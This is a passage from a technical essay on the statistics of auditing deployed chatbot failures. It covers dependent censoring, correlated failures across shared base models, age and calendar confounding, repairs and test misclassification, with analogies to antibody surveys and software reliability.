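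The direction of the bias isn't always obvious. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* makes this point about clinical trials, where some patients drop out because their health is getting worse and others because it has improved. Similarly, a company might retire chatbots that still work well when a better model comes out, which would raise the share of failures among those still in use.

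A register of every launch lets the auditor bound the error caused by missing chatbots. If the auditor knows that the vendor launched 1,000 chatbots and withdrew 150, F(6) must lie between 15% (if none of those 150 would have failed by month 6) and 30% (if all of them would have). Without the register, the auditor has no reason to suspect that any chatbots are missing.

### Why the statuses cannot confirm independent timing

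A very different curve from those fitted so far could also explain the auditor's 52 failures and 148 passes. Perhaps the 52 chatbots that failed were faulty at launch, the other 148 will never fail, and the auditor happened to test the faulty ones later. F would then be 26% from the first day onward. This would require an unusual testing schedule, but it would produce exactly the same records.

Oller, Gómez and Calle (2003), in *Likelihood inferences with interval–censored data*, proved a general version. Given any model with continuous onset times, they move some onsets to other times within the intervals the data allow. This changes the onset distribution but not the observations, so the observations alone can't identify the distribution. Knowing exact failure dates doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees*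 (2023) cites a 1975 result by Tsiatis that right-censored data can't identify the censoring mechanism.

If timing is independent, the observed failure share can fall with age only by chance, so a fall is evidence against independence. Rabinowitz proposed a rank test for such a fall in 2000, and Oller and colleagues show that, when onset times are continuous, no other pattern in the statuses can refute independence. The auditor's drop from 30% to 25% is far too small to refute it. When the dates come from a finite list, even a large fall is compatible with a condition that is weaker than independence but still justifies the standard likelihood.

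A failure curve that rises with age is not evidence that onset times and evaluation ages are independent. Oller and colleagues work through the case in which the two follow a joint log-normal distribution. If they have equal spread on the log scale, the share of evaluated deployments that fail rises with age for every correlation below 1. For example, if both have a median of 12 months and a log-scale standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, then 8% of deployments have failed by month 3, but 32% of those evaluated at month 3 fail. The observed curve climbs steadily to 50% at month 12 and 68% at month 48, when the true figure is 92%.

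### Correcting for how the evaluations arose

The best remedy is to record why each evaluation took place. In the vendor example, discarding the 150 evaluations that complaints prompted is not enough. That leaves 30 failures among 170 chatbots, or 18%, which is too low because the complaints had already removed half of the failed chatbots from the pool.

The auditor should instead weight each result by one divided by the probability that the evaluation took place. Complaints always led to an evaluation, so those 150 results have a weight of 1. The auditor picked one in five of the rest, so each of those results has a weight of 5. The estimate is (150 + 5 × 30)/(150 + 5 × 170) = 300/1,000, which matches the true 30%. The auditor could also draw a random fifth of all 1,000 chatbots, including those with complaints, and use only that sample.

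*Nonparametric analysis of dependently interval-censored failure time data* applies the same idea to people observed at irregular intervals, weighting each visit by the inverse of the rate at which such visits occur. This works only if the recorded factors explain when visits happen. The weights would be wrong if, for example, an auditor chose which chatbots to test because of an unrecorded rumour.

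When nobody recorded the reasons, outside information can sometimes replace them. For case-control samples, Jewell and van der Laan use the ratio of failed units to sound ones in the whole population to weight the standard estimator. If the vendor's logs showed that the overall share of failures was 30%, the auditor could use that figure to work out k.

Without such a figure, an analyst can assume a strength of dependence and see how the answer changes. A copula is a formula that combines two separate distributions, here those of the onset time and the evaluation age, into a joint one. In a Gaussian copula, one correlation ρ describes the dependence, and the onset distribution at age c is

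F(c) = Φ(√(1 − ρ²) Φ⁻¹(p(c)) + ρ Φ⁻¹(G(c))),

where p(c) is the share that fails among deployments evaluated at age c, G(c) is the share of evaluations that take place by age c, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose half of the deployments fail at the age by which 90% of evaluations are over. Under independence, F at that age is 50%. With ρ = 0.5 it is 74%, and with ρ = −0.5 it is 26%.

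If early failures led to early complaints, and those led to early evaluations, we would expect a positive correlation. Deployments evaluated late would then mostly be those that stayed sound for a long time, so their results would make the whole population look better than it is. Results from early evaluations would make it look worse. This differs from the vendor example because in this model every deployment is eventually evaluated, and complaints change only the date.

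*Nonparametric estimation of current status data with dependent censoring* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2012) proposed this kind of sensitivity analysis for current status data. The analyst has to specify the whole copula, including the strength of the dependence. The basic estimate can fall with age, so the paper also suggested a modification that prevents this. *A pool-adjacent-violators type algorithm for non-parametric estimation of current status data* (Titman, 2014) instead maximised the likelihood with a generalised pooling algorithm, which gives the usual estimate when the dependence is zero. *Sieve maximum likelihood regression analysis of dependent current status data* (Ma, Hu and Sun, 2015) extended the copula approach to regression. *Copula-based Cox models for dependent current status data with a cure fraction* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) allowed for units that never fail.

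Some models estimate the dependence from the data. *Smooth transformation models for survival analysis* describes one for right-censored data, in which a Gaussian copula and proportional hazards together make the correlation identifiable. But the estimate depends on the assumed form, so it is of little use to an analyst who doubts that form. Paulon and colleagues show that the Dirichlet process mixture prior, a popular choice in flexible Bayesian models, also pushes estimated onset times towards the extremes of the observed range when timing is dependent, although simple assumptions about the dependence fix this.

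The most cautious analysis makes no assumption about timing and uses only what each status proves. The 22 chatbots that failed an evaluation at month 6 or earlier count towards F(6), and the 78 that passed at month 6, 9 or 12 do not. The other 100 may or may not have begun to fail by month 6, so F(6) is between 11% and 61% for these 200 chatbots. At month 12 the range is 26% to 90%, because only the 20 chatbots that passed at that age are known not to have begun failing by then. These bounds are too wide for most purposes, which suggests how much the single estimate of 27.5% at month 6 depends on the assumption of independent timing.

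### Deployments that fail together

Even with random evaluation, the 40 chatbots that the auditor tests at month 12 may not be 40 independent pieces of evidence. They might share a base model, receive the same update, or be vulnerable to the same published attack. In any of these cases, if one has failed, the others are more likely to have failed too.

Let r be the correlation between the statuses of any two deployments in a group of m. The variance of the group's observed failure share contains the usual m individual variances plus a covariance for every pair. It comes to

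p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)r],

where p is the probability of failure. The factor in brackets is the design effect. With m = 40 and r = 0.2 it is 8.8, so the 40 chatbots provide about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. The standard error on a failure share of 50% rises from 0.08 to 0.23.

Adding more chatbots built on the same base model hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.2, a thousand such chatbots provide about as much information as five independent ones. Spreading the same 40 chatbots over eight unrelated base models, five on each, lowers the design effect to 1.8 and raises the effective sample size to 22.

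In the limit, one update gives every chatbot the failure overnight. Then r = 1, and the effective sample is a single observation. If the auditor evaluates all 40 chatbots in the following week, all 40 fail, and the ordinary formula gives a failure share of 100% with a standard error of zero. Evaluating one chatbot a week for 40 weeks would be more informative, because the switch from passes to fails would date the update to within about a week. But the auditor would still have dated only one event, and the onset distribution would remain unknown. (Such an update also ties the hazard to the calendar, which is a separate problem.)

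The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together, and they warn against multiplying component reliabilities as if they were independent. Suppose a company uses one agent to check another, and each fails on 10% of cases. Both would fail on 1% of cases if their failures were independent, but on 2.8% if the failures had a correlation of 0.2.

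Pan and colleagues also show how ignoring extra variation can create an apparent trend. They analysed reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Under the standard Poisson model, Waymo's rate of these events per mile appears to fall, with a monthly slope of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. But Waymo's counts had about twice the variance that model implies. Correcting for this raises the standard error to 0.016, and the slope is no longer distinguishable from zero. Clustering could explain the extra variance, but so could a rate that changed within the period.

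One of the two main ways to allow for clustering is to resample whole groups in the bootstrap, drawing base models instead of individual chatbots, so that each resample keeps the correlation within a group. This needs a fair number of groups. With three base models there are only ten distinct resamples. With one, every resample is identical, so the estimated error is zero even though the true uncertainty is greatest in that case. Resampling groups also doesn't make the bootstrap valid for the unsmoothed estimator when evaluation ages are continuous.

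A shared-frailty model multiplies the hazard of every deployment in a group by the same random factor. If this factor follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.5, the correlation between the statuses of two deployments in a group is about 0.2 at the age when half have failed. At that correlation, 40 chatbots built on the same base model provide only about as much information as four or five independent ones. This requires only fairly ordinary differences between base models, with a standard deviation of about 70% of the average hazard. The usual version of the model assumes that deployments in a group fail independently once the factor is fixed, so it does not account for an update that makes them all fail at once.

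If complaints prompt the evaluations and the deployments share a model, failure times can depend both on each other and on the evaluation times. *Statistical analysis of clustered or multivariate interval-censored failure time data* models both kinds of dependence with vine copulas, which build a joint distribution by linking variables two at a time. An analyst who applies this method to deployments would still have to justify the assumed form of those links.

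### Many tests that may count as one

Suppose 40 chatbots all pass. If they fail independently, the auditor can rule out a failure probability above about 7% with 95% confidence, because at that probability all 40 would pass only one time in 20. If they always pass or fail together, 40 passes provide no more evidence than one, and the auditor can rule out only probabilities above 95% with the same confidence.

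Software engineers face this problem when they test a single system many times, since repeated runs can also be correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a system that responds to occasional demands, such as the protection system of a nuclear reactor, and that passes n tests without a failure. They use a model with two unknowns: x, the probability that the system fails on a demand, and λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n passes is

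(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

When λ = x, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ = 1, the tests are perfectly correlated and this equals 1 − x for any n.

Their theorem gives the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's beliefs. Let X be the unknown value of x, f(x) the assessor's prior density for it, and b the required upper bound, with 0 < b < ½. The assessor gives probability φ₁ to negatively correlated tests and φ₂ to positively correlated ones, with φ₁ ≤ P(X ≤ b) ≤ 1 − φ₂. Over all joint priors that fit these beliefs, the smallest posterior probability that X ≤ b after n passes is 1/(1 + Q). Q is the integral over x above b of f(x) times the chance of n passes, divided by the same integral over x below b. The chance of n passes is (1 − x)ⁿ except on two intervals, whose endpoints the theorem determines. On an interval above b with prior probability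 φ₂, it is 1 − x. On an interval below b with prior probability φ₁, it is (1 − 2x)^(n − 1)/(1 − x)^(n − 2).

If φ₁ = φ₂ = 0, the result is the ordinary Bayesian answer. But if φ₂ is even slightly above zero, the lowest justified confidence eventually falls to zero as failure-free tests accumulate. Doubts about negative correlation have no apparent effect. The "unnecessity" in the title means that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation, not that dependence is harmless.

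Passing more tests can reduce confidence in a system, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 75% chance that a system fails once in 100,000 demands, a 20% chance that it fails once in 10,000 with independent tests, and a 5% chance that it fails once in 10,000 with perfectly correlated tests. After about 35,000 passes, the assessor's confidence in the lower failure rate has risen from 75% to 90%. After 300,000 passes it has fallen to 43%, because even at that rate the system should have failed about three times. The assessor begins to suspect that the tests can't reveal a failure. Salako and Zhao mention that tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or that a faulty check may let failures go undetected. For chatbots, the equivalent might be a set of prompts that a filter shared by every deployment happens to block.

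Salako and Zhao's follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), replaces the full prior density with a lower limit on X and a probability θ that X is at or below some engineering goal. The worst-case prior for failure-free tests then puts all its probability on four points. If the goal is a system with no faults at all, confidence levels off at θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ₂) instead of collapsing. With θ = 0.7, φ₂ = 0.05 and a very small b, that is 93%. A simple reactor protection system might meet that goal, but Salako and Zhao don't think self-driving software can be expected to be fault-free, and a large language model is no better a candidate.

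Another theorem in the follow-up covers tests that do produce failures. Its result depends on how many failures occur and how many come directly after another failure. A few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can detect a failure and aren't perfectly correlated. But each additional failure greatly increases the number of tests the assessor needs, and consecutive failures increase it further. Failures can be consecutive because one failure corrupts the program's internal state or because operating conditions become steadily more stressful, as Strigini noted in a 1996 paper that Salako and Zhao cite. They refer assessors to Strigini and Littlewood's 1997 guidance on carrying out such tests.

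These results are worst cases, so an assessor with good reason to rule out perfect correlation could justify more confidence. They also assume that the failure probability stays constant. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model can't represent a software update that adds or removes a fault.

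## What happens when the failure rate changes over time

An auditor evaluates a vendor's chatbots on 1 July and finds that 10% of those launched six months earlier have failed, compared with 50% of those launched twelve months earlier. Chatbots may rarely fail while new and often fail in the second half of their first year. Alternatively, a problem last autumn may have caused many of the chatbots then running to fail, and ended before the younger ones launched. Both explanations fit the evaluations exactly, but they lead to very different forecasts.

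### Age, calendar date and launch cohort

A deployment's hazard can depend on its age, the calendar date, and its launch cohort, meaning the deployments that launched at about the same time. Age matters if, for instance, an agent's memory fills up with bad examples. The date matters because a jailbreak published in March threatens every running chatbot, old or new. The cohort matters if deployments launched in one season share a weaker base model. Under stationarity, the hazard can depend only on age.

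If all the evaluations take place on one date, every older deployment also launched earlier and ran through events that the younger ones missed, so the data can't show which of these differences affects the failure rate.

The ambiguity between age and date is exact. Let h(u) be the hazard at age u if only age matters, and k(s) the hazard on date s if only the date matters. A deployment of age t on the evaluation date D launched on date D − t. If only age matters, the share that has failed is

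1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If only the date matters, the deployment has accumulated the hazard of every date from D − t to D. Counting backwards from the evaluation date, with s = D − u, the share is

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ k(D − u) du).

The two shares are equal at every age if h(u) = k(D − u), meaning that the hazard at age u in one model equals the hazard u months before the evaluation in the other. A hazard that rises with age can therefore produce the same shares as one that falls over calendar time, and evaluating more deployments on the same date would not tell them apart.

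The Weibull model fitted earlier to 200 chatbots had a hazard that falls with age. If the auditor carried out all 200 evaluations in one week, a hazard that had been rising for every chatbot over the past year would fit the results just as well. The older chatbots would then be at increasing risk of failure too, whereas under the Weibull model their risk falls as they age.

Including both effects in one formula doesn't settle the matter either. A hazard that grows at 5% per month of age and 2% per calendar month gives the same failure share at every age as one that shrinks at 2% per month of age and 5% per calendar month, provided the two hazards are equal at launch for a deployment that launches on the evaluation date.

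### Three forecasts from the same evaluations

The cumulative hazard is −log 0.9 = 0.105 for the six-month-old chatbots and −log 0.5 = 0.693 for the twelve-month-old ones, a difference of 0.588. If the failure rate depends only on age, the older chatbots accumulated this extra hazard between the ages of six and twelve months. If it depends only on the date, they accumulated it between July and December last year, before the younger chatbots existed.

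The two explanations give different risks for a six-month-old chatbot that is still sound. Under the age explanation, 90 of every 100 chatbots are still sound at six months and 40 of those 90 fail in the next six months, so the risk is 44%. Under the calendar explanation, 10% of sound chatbots failed in the most recent six months, so the risk is 10% if that rate continues.

The cohort explanation gives a third set of forecasts. If each cohort has its own constant hazard, the older chatbots fail at a rate of 5.8% a month, compared with 1.8% for the newer ones.

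| What the hazard depends on | Risk over the next six months if sound at 6 months | Risk over the next six months if sound at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 44% | No estimate |
| Calendar date | 10% | 10% |
| Launch cohort | 10% | 29% |

The vendor's best response also depends on the cause. If chatbots fail more as they age, the vendor should start retesting them when they reach six months. If the problem is specific to the older cohort, it should replace that cohort. If an event last autumn caused the failures, it should find out what happened, because the 10% forecast assumes that nothing similar happens again.

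### The same problem in antibody surveys

Epidemiologists have dealt with this ambiguity for decades. Their surveys for antibodies, a sign of past infection, often test people of different ages at one time, as the Austrian rubella study did. They call the hazard of infection the "force of infection".

*The Mathematics of Serocatalytic Models With Applications to Public Health Data* (Kamau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the popularity of the method to a 1934 study of yellow fever by Hugo Muench. His basic model has a constant infection rate λ, so the share of people with antibodies at age t is 1 − exp(−λt), the same formula as for chatbots with a constant hazard. In two places in Brazil, the share rose with age much as this formula predicts, and Muench argued, against the prevailing opinion, that yellow fever was always present there.

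In a Colombian town, by contrast, the share was roughly the same at all ages. A disease that people catch only in early childhood could produce this pattern, but so could a single outbreak that exposed everyone equally. Muench knew from the town's history, not from the blood tests, that the town had been free of yellow fever in living memory until an outbreak in 1929.

Bollaerts, Riera-Montes and colleagues (2017), in *A systematic review of varicella seroprevalence in European countries*, list three assumptions behind estimates of infection rates from antibody surveys. Immunity must be lifelong, the infection rate must not change over time, and infected people must not die sooner than others. For deployed AI models, the equivalent assumptions are that failure is permanent, the failure rate is constant, and failed systems are not withdrawn sooner than others. Bollaerts and colleagues considered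 the constant rate the strongest assumption, but they cite earlier work in which ignoring chickenpox's two-to-five-year cycles had little effect on the estimates. There is less reason to expect this for AI systems, because their models, tools and attackers can all change within a year.

Other studies assume the opposite, that the infection rate varies over time but not with age. Examples are *From Re-Emergence to Hyperendemicity*, on dengue in Brazil, and *Epidemiology of and Impact of Insecticide Spraying on Chagas Disease*, on villages in Bolivia. Under this assumption, if a larger share of 11-year-olds than 10-year-olds have antibodies, the difference comes from infections between ten and eleven years ago.

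A survey in Vietnam shows how much can depend on this choice. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (*Evidence of previous but not current transmission of chikungunya virus*, 2018) tested 546 blood samples from 2015 and found antibodies in 73, nearly all from people aged 30 or over. If infection risk depended only on age, these results would mean that people start catching chikungunya at about 30. Tran and colleagues instead gave each past period its own infection rate, the same for all ages, and concluded that transmission had largely ended about 30 years before the survey.

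Older records support them. A study after a 1963 outbreak found antibodies in 22 of 75 healthy children in Ho Chi Minh City, so children did catch the virus when it was circulating. Another study isolated the virus from 12 patients between 1978 and 1982 but found none after that, up to 1986. The 2015 survey could not have ruled out the age explanation without this outside evidence.

Comparing models cannot identify the right explanation if none of them includes it. In *The epidemiology of Mayaro virus in the Americas*, Caicedo, Charniga and colleagues (2021) fitted a constant infection rate and a year-by-year rate to 11 surveys. The rate seemed almost constant in the Amazon basin and variable in two studies elsewhere. But both models assumed equal exposure at all ages, so a pattern caused by age would have shown up as a change over time. Exposure could plausibly vary with age, because the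 virus has caused outbreaks among people who work in forests.

Kamau and colleagues estimated the effects of both age and calendar time from a single survey, of HIV among women in rural KwaZulu-Natal in 2003. Their model multiplies an age pattern by a calendar pattern, and they could estimate both because they allowed the calendar pattern to change only once, in 1980. They estimated that infection rates were about three times as high after 1980 as before. In the same tutorial, they warn that a single survey usually can't separate the two effects.

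### What repeated surveys resolve

Suppose the auditor returns on 1 January and evaluates chatbots that are six and twelve months old. The age explanation predicts the same results as before, with 10% of the younger group and 50% of the older group having failed. The calendar explanation predicts 10% and 19% if the latest failure rate continues. With 40 chatbots at each age, the difference between 50% and 19% would be easy to detect. A second bad autumn could also raise the older group's failures to 50%, but then 44% of the six-month-old chatbots would have failed too.

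Dengue researchers have used repeated surveys in this way. *Estimating Dengue Transmission Intensity from Sero-Prevalence Surveys in Multiple Countries* (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2015) uses 30 surveys based on one common type of antibody test. Of these, 28 covered a single year each, so the paper generally assumes a constant infection rate for them. In the other two, both from Nicaragua and together covering 2001 to 2007, the infection rate was 0.174 a year below the age of about four and 0.323 above it, perhaps because schoolchildren spend more time away from home. How the rate changed from year to year was much less certain. The best estimate was a cycle of 8.8 years, but the interval ran from 1.3 to 12.5 years, an unsurprisingly wide range with only seven years of data.

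*Estimating age specific prevalence and force of infection in Zimbabwe* (Birri Makota and Musenge, 2022) combined three national surveys that tested people for HIV. The surveys sampled 10,800 households in 2005–06, 10,828 in 2010–11 and 11,196 in 2015. Each drew about 400 districts at random, then households within them, and the analysis used people aged 15 to 49. Different people took part each time, so these were still one-off tests, but together they covered people of the same age at three dates and people born in the same year at three ages.

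The pair compared five models separately for men and women. In the best one, the logarithm of the cumulative hazard is a smooth function of age plus a smooth function of birth year:

log(−log(1 − π)) = f₁(age) + f₂(birth year),

where π is the share infected. Every birth cohort then has the same age pattern, multiplied by its own factor. Letting the age pattern itself differ between cohorts did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

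Among women, infection was most common at age 33 in the first survey, 36 in the second and 40 in the third. The women at each peak were born in the early or mid-1970s, so the peak stayed with roughly the same group as it aged. From the first survey alone, an analyst might have concluded that 33 was the age at which most women were infected. The estimated rate of new infections peaked much earlier for women, at 22, and at 40 for men.

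Deaths make the results for older people less reliable. Within a cohort, the estimated share of women infected falls after about age 29. HIV infection is lifelong, so apart from sampling error this share can fall only if infected women die or leave sooner than uninfected women. Birri Makota and Musenge assumed that excess deaths were negligible and acknowledged that this assumption was crude.

No number of surveys can distinguish a steady trend across birth cohorts from a steady trend over calendar time combined with a different age pattern, because people born a year later reach any given age a year later. For chatbots, "each month's launches are 2% safer than the last" and "the world gets 2% safer each month" can fit the data equally well. Repeated evaluations can still reveal sudden changes and bends in the trend, which are often what an auditor most needs to find.

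### Failures that somebody repairs

So far, we have assumed that every failure lasts until the evaluation. But vendors patch chatbots, so a chatbot that passes may have failed in March and been fixed in May.

Suppose sound deployments begin to fail at a constant rate a, and failing ones return to a sound state at a constant rate b. Let p(t) be the share failing at age t. New failures add a(1 − p) per month and repairs remove bp, so

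dp/dt = a(1 − p) − bp.

If every deployment is sound at launch, the solution is

p(t) = a/(a + b) × (1 − exp(−(a + b)t)).

The share of deployments failing at any one time rises and levels off at a/(a + b). If the failure and repair rates are both 0.05 a month, 35% of deployments are failing at month 12, and 45% have failed at least once by then. The share failing never exceeds 50%, although nearly all deployments eventually fail at least once. An auditor who ignores repair and fits a constant hazard to the 35% would estimate a failure rate of −log(0.65)/12, or 0.036 a month, which is more than a quarter too low.

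The error grows as deployments get older. The same calculation gives a hazard of 0.046 at month 3 and 0.025 at month 24, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant. An irreversible failure whose hazard dropped from 5% a month at launch to 2.3% at month 12 would produce exactly the same results over that year.

Evaluations at a single age can't determine both rates. Each row of this table gives 35% failing at month 12:

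| Repair rate per month | Onset rate per month | Share that has ever failed by month 12 | Half of present failures began within the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 35% | 6.6 months |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 45% | 5.7 months |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 74% | 3.2 months |

Faster repair means that more deployments have failed at some point and that the failures still present are more recent. An auditor who ignores repair will therefore tend to date existing failures too early and miss many that have already been repaired.

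Antibodies can fade too, and the same formula applies. Capai, Masse and colleagues (2023), in *Seroprevalence of anti-HEV IgG in children*, studied hepatitis E in Corsica, where the share of people with antibodies levels off at 60–70% from the late twenties. Earlier data from adults alone could not show whether people were losing antibodies about as fast as others gained them or infection was mainly a risk in childhood. Combining results from 856 children with those from 1,094 adults pointed to antibody loss. The estimated chance of infection was only 2.2% a year below the age of ten and 5.4% above it, and immunity lasted an estimated 46 years (interval 27 to 87). Together with the higher infection rate, that duration implies an eventual plateau of about 72%.

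If each unit fails and recovers at most once, the share failing at a given age is the share that has ever failed minus the share that has recovered. *Enteropathogen antibody dynamics and force of infection among children in low-resource settings* uses this relation for antibodies in Kenyan children. Because recoveries are subtracted, the share failing can fall with age, which is impossible for an irreversible failure under stationarity.

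*Age-Specific Seroprevalence of Human Parvovirus B19 in Thailand* found such a fall among children aged five and under. A constant infection rate fitted people aged six and over well, but positive results were about 31 times as common as it predicted at ages 0 to 2, and about 10 times as common at ages 3 to 5. The analysis excluded these children because the model assumed lifelong immunity. Similarly, if the youngest chatbots failed most often, an auditor could suspect that they launch with faults that early patches remove.

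The failing share depends heavily on how fast repairs happen. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) reports that organisations have historically fixed between 6.6% and 27.1% of their software vulnerabilities per month. With an onset rate of 0.05, repair at the slower speed would hold the failing share at about 42%, and repair at the faster speed would hold it at about 14%. These repair rates come from conventional software, and repairs to AI systems may be faster or slower.

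Repair can also affect estimates of how risk changes with age. Shaffer and Voicu measured the time from a vulnerability's publication to its entry in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Their Weibull fit has a shape parameter of 0.605, so the hazard falls with age. They attribute this partly to attackers moving on to newer targets and partly to defenders patching. Patching reduces the number of vulnerable systems, but an unpatched system may still be in as much danger as before. The fit leaves out vulnerabilities that never entered the catalogue.

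The formula assumes that repairs happen one at a time, but a vendor's patch often reaches every deployment at once. Suppose 5% of working chatbots begin to fail each month, and a patch every three months fixes all the failing ones. Just before a patch, 14% of chatbots older than three months are failing, and right after it, none are. Testing a four-month-old chatbot gives the same information as testing a four-year-old one, because both results depend only on what has happened since the last patch. It would be better to measure time from the last patch than from launch.

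### Updates that raise the hazard overnight

An update can also make things worse. Suppose a vendor's chatbots fail at 1% a month until an update on 1 March raises the rate to 10% for all of them. On 1 July, the failure shares are:

| Age on 1 July | Share that has failed |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 18% |
| 4 months | 33% |
| 8 months | 36% |
| 12 months | 38% |

The curve climbs steeply up to four months and then almost levels off. An auditor who assumes stationarity would conclude that chatbots are fragile when new and safe once they have survived four months. The auditor would estimate that a sound twelve-month-old chatbot has a 6% risk of failing over the next six months. The true risk is 45%, because the update affects old chatbots as much as new ones.

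A second round of evaluations on 1 September would show whether the bend comes from the update or from age. The bend will be at an age of six months if it comes from the update, and still at four months if it comes from age.

An update that applies only to new launches produces a different pattern. If older chatbots keep the previous version and its 1% hazard, then by 1 July, 33% of chatbots just under four months old have failed, but only 4% of those just over four months old. Kamau and colleagues show that a hazard that depends only on the date can't produce such a drop, because older groups have been exposed to all the same hazards as younger ones. If failures are irreversible, a hazard that depends only on age can't produce it either. A large drop with age therefore suggests that cohorts differ, that failed chatbots were repaired, or that chatbots were selectively evaluated or withdrawn.

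Some updates break deployments immediately instead of raising their hazard. If a faulty release makes 30% of running chatbots fail overnight and few fail otherwise, the share that have failed will be about 30% among chatbots launched before the release, whatever their age, and close to zero among those launched later with a corrected version. The 1929 outbreak left the same pattern in the Colombian town.

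Dating a change from one round of evaluations is difficult. Tran and colleagues compared 16 models in which chikungunya transmission ended at different times. In the best model for Ho Chi Minh City, which had 136 samples, transmission ended between 1976 and 1980, but models in which it ended as late as between 1991 and 1995 fitted nearly as well. Giving every period its own rate avoids choosing a date, but it makes each rate less certain. When Kamau and colleagues analysed mumps in Britain with a separate rate for every year of age, the highest annual chance of infection was 36%, with an interval from 24% to 52%. With four broad age bands, the highest was 25%.

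The problem is much easier when the date of the change is known. For Ebola in Sierra Leone, Kamau and colleagues set the infection rate to zero before the 2014 outbreak and estimated a single rate from then on. An auditor with a vendor's release notes could use the date of each update in the same way. But release notes don't cover silent changes, and an auditor who tries many possible dates may eventually find an apparent change that is only noise.

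## How often a single evaluation gives the wrong result

An evaluation can pass a chatbot that has the failure or fail one that doesn't, and every estimate so far has ignored these errors. A chatbot that leaks data in one reply out of 200 may well pass a test of 100 prompts, and an automatic grader may mistake an invented customer record for a real one. These errors shift the onset curve by different amounts at different ages, and testing more chatbots doesn't average them out.

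### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose the auditor's test has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, and that 375 of 1,000 chatbots have failed. On average, the test correctly flags 262.5 of the 375 and wrongly flags 12.5 of the 625 that have not failed. In total, it flags 275 of the 1,000 chatbots, or 27.5%.

In general, if p is the share that fails the evaluation at some age, then

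p = sensitivity × F + (1 − specificity) × (1 − F),

and solving for F gives

F = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The auditor's pooled estimate for months 6 and 9 was 27.5%. Correcting for these error rates raises it to 0.255/0.68 = 37.5%. The same correction raises the month 12 estimate from 50% to 71%, but the month 1 estimate from 10% to only 12%.

*Misclassification of current status data* (McKeown and Jewell, 2010) proves that this correction gives the maximum likelihood estimate if the analyst takes the steps in the right order. The analyst first pools adjacent violators in the recorded results, as usual, then raises any estimate below 1 − specificity to that value, lowers any estimate above the sensitivity to that value, and applies the formula last. The limits matter because even when every chatbot is sound, some will fail by mistake. If the specificity were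 0.88, that share would be 12%, so the auditor's 10% at month 1 would be raised to 12%, and the formula would give F(1) = 0.

False alarms and missed failures cancel when F, the true share of chatbots that have failed, equals (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is about 6% for the auditor's test. The recorded share is too high when F is below that point and too low when F is above it. Even when every chatbot has failed, the test records only about 70% as failures, apart from chance variation, so an auditor who ignores test errors might conclude that 30% are immune.

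Error rates that are the same at every age can therefore make a constant hazard appear to fall. McKeown and Jewell simulated samples of 500 units with a constant hazard of 0.5 and a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. Without correction, the average estimate of the share of units that had failed was 31% at an age when the true share was 18%, and 66% at a later age when it was 75%. The uncorrected estimates imply a hazard of 0.91 up to the first age and 0.30 between the two ages. The corrected averages, 18% and 77%, were close to the true values.

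Correcting the estimate by dividing by 0.68 makes it less precise, widening the auditor's margin of error at month 12 from 15 percentage points to about 23. The result for any one chatbot is also less certain. At month 6, about 5% of fail results are false alarms, and 16% of the chatbots that pass have in fact failed. At month 1, when few chatbots have failed, 18% of fail results are false alarms.

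### Why the error rates must come from outside the data

The auditor's 200 results fit every column of this table equally well:

| Evaluation age | Perfect test | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.98 | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.92 | Sensitivity 0.50, specificity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 12% | 3% | 20% |
| 3 months | 15% | 19% | 11% | 30% |
| 6 months | 27.5% | 37.5% | 31% | 55% |
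| 9 months | 27.5% | 37.5% | 31% | 55% |
| 12 months | 50% | 71% | 68% | 100% |

Each column predicts the same share of fails at each age, so all the columns have the same likelihood. Apart from sampling error, the results show only that sensitivity is at least 0.50 and specificity at least 0.90. The middle two columns show that specificity matters most at young ages, when a few false alarms can make up a large share of the fails. By month 12, specificity hardly matters and the estimate depends mainly on sensitivity.

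Titman (2016), in *Non-parametric maximum likelihood estimation of interval censored failure time data*, explains that the analyst must know the error rates beforehand if each unit has only one test, but can estimate them together with the onset curve if tests continue after a positive result. If failure is irreversible, a chatbot that fails in March, passes in April and fails in May must have had at least one wrong result. If testing stops at the first fail, the data can't contain such contradictions, and the analyst again needs error rates from another source.

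One outside source of error rates is a validation sample, in which a slower, more reliable method establishes whether each model has the failure. McKeown and Jewell suggest including this sample in the likelihood so that the final interval reflects uncertainty in the error rates. This uncertainty can be large. If the auditor runs the test on 20 chatbots known to have the failure and detects it in 14, the sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Even with a known specificity of 0.98, the corrected estimate at month 6 then ranges from 29% to 53%, before allowing for sampling error in the observed 27.5%.

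Correcting the curve with guessed error rates can be worse than not correcting it. When McKeown and Jewell applied the correction for a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 to results from a perfect test, it changed 18% to 2% and 75% to 92%.

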